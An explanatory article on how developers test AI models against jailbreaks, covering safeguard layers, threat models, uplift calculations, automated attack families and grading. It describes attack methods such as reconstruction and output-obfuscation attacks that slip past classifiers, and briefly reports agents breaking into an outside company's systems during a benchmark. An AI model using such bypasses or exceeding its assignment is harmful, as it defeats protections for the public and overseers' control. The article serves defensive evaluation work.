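# Testing AI models against jailbreaks before release, and rebuilding the tests from real incidents

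## What a jailbreak test examines

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does something its safeguards should prevent. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers guard most heavily against requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and with breaking into computer systems. Before they release a model, they try to jailbreak it themselves and invite outsiders to try. These attempts never find every jailbreak, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's strongest models, says it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against them. People keep finding new jailbreaks after release, and developers can turn those into further tests.

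A jailbreak test examines both the model and the protections around it. A commercial AI service has several layers of these protections, and a test result means little unless the reader knows which ones were running.

### The path of one request

If a user asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to write a program that exploits a flaw in a web browser, the model will ordinarily refuse, because developers train their models to decline dangerous requests (refusal training). This first layer of defense is inside the model, and a jailbreak has to get around it.

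Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check its traffic and block whatever they classify as harmful. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a set of rules it writes, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of permitting help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most dangerous controlled chemicals. The classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks the request or answer.

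The simplest outcome is a block, where the user gets no answer. With Fable 5, the system instead notifies the user and hands the request to a weaker Claude model, which is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 is capable but cannot give a malicious user as much help. The test has to record which model wrote each answer, because an answer from the weaker model is not evidence that anyone got past the stronger model's safeguards.

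The last layer works after the conversation has ended. The developer searches its logs for misuse that can't be detected from a single exchange, such as an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. CMOtech UK reported that Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days for this purpose. Anthropic has since loosened the rule for some business customers. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the model's successor, those customers will hold the data in their own cloud storage and by default do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention, which presumably leaves little data for this layer to search.

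OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the company's GPT-6 Astra model, describes a similar stack: refusals in the model, classifiers around it, and detection after the fact. Anthropic calls this approach "defence in depth". No layer is reliable alone, and the developer is betting that an attacker who beats one will fail at another.

### Why one classifier reads both sides

Anthropic's earlier design used an input classifier and an output classifier that worked separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers about the company's own product, reported two families of attack that got past it. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by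 replacing the names of dangerous substances with innocent words. Both attacks work because each classifier checks only the input or only the output, and neither looks harmful on its own.

An exchange classifier first checks the request alone, then checks the answer in the context of the request, in small batches as the model produces it. A disguised answer is much easier to recognise next to the instructions for disguising it. Scattered fragments also often become detectable once the model starts to reassemble them. When people attacked both designs with Anthropic's consent, the exchange classifier had less than half as many serious breaks per attempt as the other design.

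However, the exchange classifier was larger than the old output classifier, and the safeguards as a whole took about 50% more computation. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first classifier can flag too many exchanges without affecting users, because a false alarm only triggers the second check.

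The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second-stage one, and it passed on about a tenth of the traffic. The average exchange therefore cost 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of what it would have cost to run the second-stage classifier on everything. The reported saving over the single exchange classifier is larger, a factor of 5.4, but much of that came from a newer second-stage classifier that was itself about three times cheaper.

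The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula that scores harmfulness from the model's internal activations (numbers it already computes while writing). The team estimates that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs roughly 8 billion. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's, which helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

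| System | Computation (earlier design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the last column, the final system refuses slightly more than the cascade before it. Anthropic measures its reported 87% drop in refusals against the 0.38% figure for the first published version, not against the top row here.

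### Bypasses, false positives and the safety margin

A bypass is a case where the system answered a request it should have blocked. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. Anthropic's first classifiers, for example, lowered it from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Some developers instead publish the share of attacks the model refused. OpenAI reports 91.5% for Astra on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests and 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

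An attack success rate can be misleading if it ignores the number of attempts or the quality of the answers. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Jailbreaks also often make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. A garbled, useless answer should not count as a success, but a test that only checks whether the model refused will count it as one.

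The opposite error is a false positive, in which the safeguards block a harmless request. The share of traffic refused, shown in the table above, is only a rough guide to how often this happens, because some of those refusals will have been correct.

Anthropic produces many of its false positives on purpose. If requests were ranked from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, a classifier with its threshold exactly at the edge of harm would let some harmful requests through, because it makes mistakes and because users try to trick it. So the developer sets the threshold on the harmless side of that edge. The safety margin is the range between the threshold and the first requests that might be harmful. The system blocks requests in this range even though they are probably fine.

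A wider margin is safer but more annoying to users. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model and blocked almost every biology query at launch. A revision in August 2026 cut the biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic uses "false positive" in two ways. Its documentation for Fable 5.1 applies the term to requests "the classifier is not intended to block", which would exclude the whole margin, while other Anthropic posts include the margin. Two false positive rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

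The margin also sorts jailbreaks by how much they matter:

- A minor bypass gets past the classifier but only reaches the margin. The user obtains something that was probably harmless all along. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 here, including the one that led to the model's temporary suspension.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour that the developer really did want to stop. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker gets that one thing and must start again for the next.
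- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests with one technique. Cunningham and colleagues use a working definition: the technique must succeed consistently on a majority of the test questions in a field.

The scheme is sensible, and an attack success rate that lumps all of these together is not very informative. But the developer decides where the margin ends, so "minor" is partly the developer's judgment of its own work. That boundary also changes, so the same answer can be a failure in one month's test and correct behaviour in another's. In June, a prompt that got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities counted as a bypass. Fable 5.1 finds vulnerabilities for anyone who asks, though it is still not allowed to write the exploits.

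### Safeguards off, safeguards on

A capability test measures how much a model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards. Testers therefore remove the safeguards first, since refusals would hide what the model knows. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's production classifiers off. For some of the most sensitive biology questions, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals. On a set of questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report accompanying the release.

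A test of safeguards has to be run with them on, using a model that could do the harmful thing if they failed. If the model lacks that ability, a low attack success rate may only reflect that inability. Anthropic tested ability and safeguards separately for its September release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of protection. It measured hacking ability on Mythos 5.1 with the cybersecurity safeguards off. It then tested the safeguards on Fable 5.1 through its own evaluation, attacks by two outside organisations and automated tools from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

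Many published results fall in between. The jailbreak scores in the Astra system card come from the model with its refusal training but without the classifiers that surround it in production, and OpenAI says they measure "only one layer". They don't measure a real user's odds of getting through, which ought to be lower.

### Two kinds of incident

The first question about anything that goes wrong after release is whether a person was trying to make it happen. In a bypass incident, someone outside the developer's planned tests gets a released system to answer a request it should have blocked. In an agent incident, a model acting through tools (running commands, browsing, calling other software) does something unauthorised in a real system. The best-known case of 2026 is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, while working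 on a hacking benchmark, though nobody had jailbroken them.

To build a test from a bypass, the tester can resend the original prompt or conversation. An agent incident has no attack prompt to save, so the tester has to rebuild the task, the tools and whatever else was within the agent's reach. The defences also differ. OpenAI protects against unauthorised actions mainly by training the model to stay within its assignment, with a second set of classifiers that check its reasoning and actions and can stop the work.

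### Why a fixed test set ages

When a developer runs every new model against the same jailbreak prompts, scores will probably rise from year to year, but the rise becomes less meaningful over time. The prompts are ones that worked against older models, and developers train newer models to resist such attacks while attackers move on to other methods. OpenAI's fixed set for Astra came from attacker programs instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that those models' lower scores were therefore expected. The company drew half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training, and it also ran adaptive attackers that read each reply and change their approach over several turns. Old prompts are still useful because a fix for one weakness can reopen another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes both rerunning jailbreaks from earlier test periods, to check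 that they still fail, and running new rounds with the latest automated attackers.

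## Deciding what the safeguards must withstand

Before anyone attacks the model, the developer has to write down who the attacker is, which requests the system must block, and how much the attacker must achieve for the safeguards to count as having failed. Without these details, no test can refute the claim that a model is "robust to jailbreaks", because the developer can always reply that a successful attacker was unusually skilled or that the answer was harmless. Suppose the developer instead claimed that a person with no training in biology and $30,000 to spend can't get detailed help with a weapon in under two months. A tester could check that claim and might well find it false.

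### The five steps of the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives an order of work for this. The institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models both before and after release. At each step the developer writes something down:

1. The requirement. A developer can take this from its own usage policy, so that a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes "safeguards must prevent users" from doing so. AISI also wants the developer to name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes about them.
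2. The safeguards it plans to use. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers from getting access at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside AISI's scope.
3. The evidence that the safeguards work. This can include attacks by people, automated attacks and results on existing sets of prompts, for the whole system or for single layers. AISI recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or check what the developer gathered.
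4. A schedule for testing again, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. A justification, which argues from the evidence and the schedule that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it. AISI would like outside reviewers to see this and the public to get at least a redacted version.

The justification is the hard part because no safeguard is perfect, so none can meet an absolute standard like "must prevent". The developer therefore needs a measure of how well the safeguards work and a level that is good enough. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later post by the AI Security Institute, treats the choice of measure and threshold as the open problem.

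### Specifying the attacker

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an early example of a developer publicly describing its attacker. Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of stricter protections that the company applies under its Responsible Scaling Policy when it can't rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy requires safeguards that are robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and Anthropic had to decide what that meant in practice.

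After consulting outside specialists, Anthropic assumed an attacker without expert training who would work on the weapon for weeks or months and need answers to dozens of questions. A jailbreak that works only once is of little use to such an attacker, so Anthropic concentrated on what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions and leave the answers accurate and detailed.

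Anthropic then considered seven ways such a person might get sustained help. The attacker could find a universal jailbreak on the internet, discover one alone or buy one. They could abuse an exemption meant for trusted customers. They could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or use a copy stolen by someone else. Or they could ask harmless-looking questions whose combined answers are dangerous. Anthropic judged the publicly known jailbreak the most likely route and the others unlikely. Jailbreak tests can provide some evidence about how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and harmless-looking questions, but not about whether someone could steal the weights.

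Anthropic's main analysis also excluded attackers who get a good plan from the model in a single sitting and carry it out over months with no further help from AI. The company acknowledged that it had no confident view of how likely this was. The exclusion matters for testing because such an attacker wouldn't need a universal jailbreak, and a narrow one might be enough.

Anthropic declined to set a numerical target, arguing that nobody could ground an estimate of this risk in real-world statistics. It read the policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. That is reasonable, but people could easily disagree about whether an obstacle is significant. Outsiders could, however, check one prediction Anthropic made in the report, that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

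Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define the attacker more precisely, though for an imaginary developer. Their "novice" has little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, and counts as making an attempt only after more than two weeks of work. Testers who attack the system for the developer must have at least the same access as this novice, including the internet, other AI models, black markets and anything the developer has published about its safeguards. The budget matters because jailbreaks can be bought. A novice with nearly $30,000 could outbid the $26,000 that Anthropic offered in May 2025 as its top reward for reporting a universal jailbreak.

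Both specifications describe amateur attackers. A safeguard that meets them could still fail against a professional hacking group, which is a serious limitation for cybersecurity.

### Sorting the requests

The developer also has to decide which requests the system should block. This is hard in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

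| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
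| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Prohibited requests are those where attackers gain far more than defenders do. High-risk requests cover work that penetration testers do every day, and only authorisation separates them from criminals. A classifier that sees only the text can't determine whether the user has permission, so Fable 5 blocks these requests from everyone, while vetted organisations can use the less restricted Mythos. Testers who use the same prompts for both products need a separate set of expected answers for each.

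Requests in the low-risk category are hard to score. Anthropic wants many of them to succeed and deliberately blocks many others, so neither an answer nor a block is clearly a mistake. Counting every answer as a bypass would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. It makes sense to leave these requests out of the attack success rate and report separately how often the system blocks them.

Some requests will also change category without any change to Fable 5. Under the cybersecurity scheme, whether finding a particular software flaw is high-risk depends on whether other widely available models can find it, so a competitor's release can move the request into the low-risk category. Every label in that scheme's test set should therefore carry a date. In the ASL-3 report, by contrast, Anthropic measured added harm against a fixed baseline, the tools attackers had in 2023.

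Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover ordinary fraud or cheating in games, and the company doesn't try to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), which it publishes anyway. A tester who reports any of these as a cybersecurity bypass has misunderstood what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

For a weapons test, Clymer and colleagues want specialists to write requests for every stage of the path to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The developer should keep these requests from the team that builds the safeguards, or the team may tailor the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to the attackers hired for the test, the developer can substitute milder ones, but it has to show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the substitutes just as thoroughly.

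### From hours of effort to a release decision

Suppose tests show that a skilled attacker needs 40 hours to get past the safeguards. Whether that is enough depends on how many attackers would give up sooner and how much harm the rest would do. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI and the nonprofit Redwood Research, try to answer this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

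The main claim is that the assistant adds less than some amount of expected harm, T. This claim has three parts. The first is that the assistant can only push risk above T by helping novices along one particular path. The second is that this help stays below T with the safeguards and certain procedures in place. The third is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place for as long as the model is available. Most of the effort goes into supporting the second part.

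Each member of the red team first tries to obtain answers to the harmful requests, in any order, while the developer records the time. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards). This gives a curve for each person, showing requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. Real users would also lose time when the developer banned their accounts. The developer leaves red-teamers' accounts open but tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty, based on how long a separate team takes to open new accounts after a ban. The developer then combines the individual curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. Clymer and colleagues also describe a separate test of patching.

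The next stage is what they call an uplift model, which converts this delay into expected harm. Specialists estimate four things:

- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the damage from one successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying
- p_none(t), the chance of success after time t with no AI assistant

Tests of the unguarded model help them estimate p_pre(t), the chance of success with that model's help, and Q, the number of requests an attacker makes per day. The red team supplies E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. The chance of success with the guarded model, p_post, then follows from one equation:

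p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In words, an attacker who would have needed r/Q days with the unguarded model reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later. The uplift U is the expected yearly harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected yearly harm with no assistant:

U = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

In the published paper, the formula for the case with no assistant has p_pre, which must be a mistake for p_none. Anyone who uses the formula as printed will get the wrong answer.

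If U is below T, the developer can release the model. The paper gives few numerical inputs, so all the figures in this example are invented except its two-week minimum. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each success does $50 million of damage. Ninety of the attackers give up after 30 days and ten after 90. Without AI, the ten persistent attackers each have a 2% chance of succeeding and the rest have none. With the unguarded model, the chance is zero for less than two weeks of work, 1% after 15 days, 5% after 30, 8% after 45 and 20% after 90. The developer has set T at $20 million a year.

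| Situation | Productive days (30-day / 90-day attackers) | Expected successes per year | Expected harm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | none with AI | 0.2 | $10 million | – |
| No safeguards | 30 / 90 | 6.5 | $325 million | $315 million |
| One day of evasion per productive day | 15 / 45 | 1.7 | $85 million | $75 million |
| Two days of evasion per productive day | 10 / 30 | 0.5 | $25 million | $15 million |
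| Nine days of evasion per productive day | 3 / 9 | 0 | $0 | −$10 million |

The developer can release the model if attackers need two days of evasion for each productive day, but not if they need only one. Much of the difference comes from the 90 less persistent attackers, who in the two-day case give up before reaching the two-week minimum. Safeguards can be worth having even if they all eventually fail, provided that most attackers give up first.

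The developer has to keep testing after release, since many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues give the developer one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access once it sees the risk heading towards T. To check whether a month is quick enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk took three months to pass T, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. That result comes from example settings, and they call the one-month limit arbitrary.

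### The weakest assumptions

In the last row of the table, the assistant appears to make the world safer than having no AI. This result comes from assuming that attackers keep making the same requests in the same order, however long the evasion takes. Real attackers would give up on the assistant and go back to their other tools, so their chance of success should never fall below p_none. A developer can fix this by making p_none the minimum in the calculation. A harder problem is that attackers may use the assistant only for questions it will easily answer and look up the rest elsewhere, in which case they would lose less time than the equation predicts.

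The specialists' estimates are a bigger worry. Uplift is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage per success, so if there were really 1,000 attempts a year in the example, the $15 million would become $150 million and the release would be a mistake. Nobody has good data on how many people would try. Anthropic gave much the same reason for refusing to set a number in its ASL-3 report. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

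Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety researchers should use studies with human participants to measure how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. Such studies could replace some of the guesswork in p_none and p_pre, but they wouldn't show how many people want to build a weapon.

The safety case also depends on red-teamers being more capable, on average, than individual novices. That is probably true if the developer hires well, but the average may be the wrong comparison. Once one user out of millions finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, every novice can use it. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the red team search the web for jailbreaks and buy them throughout the deployment. However, they assume in their simulation that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, which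 seems optimistic.

The one-month response only works if causing harm takes much longer than a month, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem. Cyberattacks may already be one such threat. When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, it said that the model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security holes and work out attacks on a range of strongly defended targets without step-by-step human direction. Someone who had jailbroken such a model might need days rather than months to cause harm. The safety case therefore suits slow weapons projects much better than fast computer attacks. To guard against fast attacks, a developer would have to rely more on society's defences, such as finding and fixing flaws in important systems before attackers can use them. AISI lists this as an alternative line of argument.

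Developers can compensate for this uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values for every estimate, but Clymer and colleagues warn that an overly pessimistic evaluation will "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. The uplift model is probably more useful for showing which estimate a release decision depends on than for the dollar figure it produces.

### Raw model, safeguarded model or both

The uplift model needs results from the AI model both with and without safeguards. Companies don't always publish both sets. Bowen, Dombrowski and two colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that they should.

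Bowen and colleagues argue that test results with and without safeguards can each mislead on their own. A model may appear safe only because it knows little, so its results don't show whether the same safeguards would work on a more capable successor. And if the safeguards look strong but nobody has tested the raw model, nobody knows how bad a failure would be. Bowen and colleagues want companies to be required to disclose both results to approved government bodies, with some minimum of public reporting.

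FAR.AI's summary of the paper, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, illustrates this with four models from 2024. The team measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judged by knowledge alone, the two would have seemed equally dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied less than 15% of the time, but they scored only 55% and 45% on knowledge, so a failure of their safeguards would have mattered less. FAR.AI used the mild questions as a stand-in for testing the raw models, which it could not access, and it describes its risk thresholds as arbitrary.

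In early 2025, FAR.AI found that most companies reported only one configuration. Anthropic's recent system cards cover several, so the reader has to check which one each result belongs to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the robustness of Fable's safeguards, but the company ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos, which most people can't use. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 covers at least three configurations. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, used a helpful-only variant to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, and judged the model's cybersecurity safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1.

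Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card on a biology exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The estimate is for uplift with looser safeguards, so it doesn't show how much of that help a Fable user could get.

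OpenAI's jailbreak scores for Astra leave out the production classifiers. The company's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections for jailbreaks and for jailbreaks over several turns. Its scores can be compared with Astra's only if the same layers were running. OpenAI has also removed a layer in a test of GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised hacking model. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model stayed within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time "without deployment safety prompts", compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That test measures whether an agent exceeds its assignment and provides little evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

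FAR.AI found that Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards on and gave little detail about methods. Google has released several generations of Gemini since then, so its practice may have changed.

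## Building and running the automated tests

Once the developer has written down what the safeguards must withstand, programs can do much of the attacking. In an automated jailbreak test, programs take a list of harmful requests, disguise them or argue for them, send them to the safeguarded model and grade the answers. They can make thousands of attempts and then repeat them on the next model. Developers also hire people to attack their models, because programs mostly vary known methods.

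The tester chooses harmful requests, combines them with several attack families (groups of attacks that share a technique), and adds harmless requests that look similar. The tester then runs everything several times, grades the answers, and reports how often the model answered harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. Choices at each step can change the score a lot.

### Choosing the requests

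Developers should choose requests that match the written requirement. A developer worried about novices building weapons needs the specialist-written requests described earlier and can leave out requests about insults and trademarks, but one looking for unexpected weaknesses needs a much wider list. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models using a list of 7,826 "harmful intents", short statements of something an attacker might want. The list covers ten categories, ranging from child exploitation and malware to copyright infringement and bad medical advice.

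An average over such a mixture is hard to interpret. The 55 subcategories also range from 28 intents to 599, so the largest counts about 21 times as much toward the average as the smallest. Testers can avoid this by reporting each category separately or giving each the same weight.

Anyone can run a public set of requests and compare the results, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or not. To prevent this, the security firm Gray Swan keeps the test items private in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, but outsiders then can't check the items for mistakes. Tests can also draw on real traffic. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from conversations that resemble difficult real ones, choosing cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. These cases are realistic, but error rates on them don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

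Before trying any jailbreaks, the tester should send every request in plain form. If the model answers one, an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for it, and the problem is in the model's training or in the requirement.

### Adding attacks and harmless look-alikes

Automated attacks differ mainly in whether they react to the model. A fixed disguise, such as an encoding or a standard role-play template, changes every request in the same way. In a persuasive attack, another language model rewrites the request once to make it sound legitimate. An adaptive attack uses the model's replies to improve its next attempt. Franco ran two adaptive attacks: PAIR, which rewrites a prompt in a loop after each refusal, and TAP, which branches into alternative prompts and drops the unpromising ones.

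Fixed disguises take few resources to run, and every model gets exactly the same input, so results can be compared directly. But they rarely work against recent models. In Franco's study, 46,956 attempts per model produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 17 of Fable 5. Adaptive attacks find far more jailbreaks, but each model faces different prompts, and a low score may only reflect a weak attacking program. Testers need both kinds of attack and should include at least one adaptive attacker that the developer never used in training.

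A system that blocks everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests, so the tester also needs harmless ones. The most informative harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary, such as a request to analyse the logs of a hacked server alongside a request to hack one. They should lie outside the safety margin. The tester can also apply the attack styles to harmless requests. If the system answers a plain request for a cake recipe but blocks an encoded one, the classifier is reacting to the encoding.

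Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, using four public evaluations and the company's own adversarial test. A single number is convenient for someone choosing a model, but a developer needs the two rates separately, because the combined score can stay the same when one improves and the other worsens. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its Claude Code cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

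The tester then runs each combination several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. For example, if the tester sends 200 requests both plainly and under each of four attack families, and runs each version ten times, the test takes 200 × 5 × 10 = 10,000 runs. Every run should start in a new conversation with the settings that real users get. The tester should log the date, the model version and the safeguards that were on.

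### Grading the answers

The simplest grader, refusal matching, searches the answer for phrases like "I can't help with that" and counts everything else as a success for the attacker. It costs almost nothing to run, and two testers with the same list of phrases will get the same score. But it counts useless answers as bypasses and misses answers that open with a refusal and then supply the information. When Franco read a random sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, about a fifth began with refusing, defensive or educational language. One reply, which a grader that looks only at the opening would have marked safe, declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

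A model grader is a second language model that reads the request and the whole answer and applies a written rubric. The rubric should distinguish between an answer that merely attempts the task and one that is correct and specific enough to bring the attacker closer to the goal. If specialists list in advance what a helpful answer must contain, the grader can check for each item and is less likely to be misled by a confident tone. A score between 0 and 1, like the one Clymer and colleagues use in their safety case, also records partial help that a yes-or-no grade would miss.

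Model graders can greatly overcount successful attacks. Franco's attack programs used a fast scorer to decide which prompts to pursue. Franco then sent every apparent success to a panel of five other models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, and counted an attempt only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful. For PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8, 15.5% of the apparent successes met that standard. Without the panel, the attack success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%.

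The panel members also disagreed. Four each rated between 58% and 67% of the apparent successes harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% harmful. As a result, an attempt usually counted only when the other four all rated it harmful. The panel received only attempts that the fast scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find bypasses that the scorer had missed.

People should check a sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it marked safe. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a grader flags 50 of 1,000 answers as bypasses. Specialists read all 50 and agree with 30. They also read 200 of the 950 unflagged answers and find two bypasses, or 1%, which suggests nine or ten among all 950. The best estimate is then about 40 bypasses in total. Because only two missed bypasses were found, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed is wide, from about 1 to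 34. Reading more of the answers marked safe would improve the estimate more than rereading the flagged ones. For weapons questions, the readers have to be specialists, because other people can't easily tell a confident wrong answer from a right one.

### The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later attacked Fable 5.1 using two of the four attack families. The attacks ran through a standard programming interface and needed no human expert during the run. The table gives the share of attempts that the panel confirmed.

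| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises (H4RM3L) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP and PAP together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so the last row is the fairest comparison.

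An adaptive "attempt" here is a whole search for a jailbreak that serves one intent. A PAIR attempt could involve up to 96 prompts (12 rounds in 8 parallel streams), so the 7.66% is a success rate per attempt, not per message. Most successes came early, however. Against the two Fable models, about half of TAP's came at the first of its three steps.

Fable 5.1 did worse than the model it replaced, mostly because of persuasion attacks. Chance can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval around Fable 5's 0.42% runs only from about 0.3% to 0.6% with 7,826 attempts. But Franco used a newer open-weight model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, and a better attacker would make any target look weaker. Franco replies that a better attacker should have raised the success of every attack family about equally, and that TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

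That reply is only partly convincing. A persuasive attack gets one try, so the quality of its writing may matter more than it does in a search that can try again after a bad prompt. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

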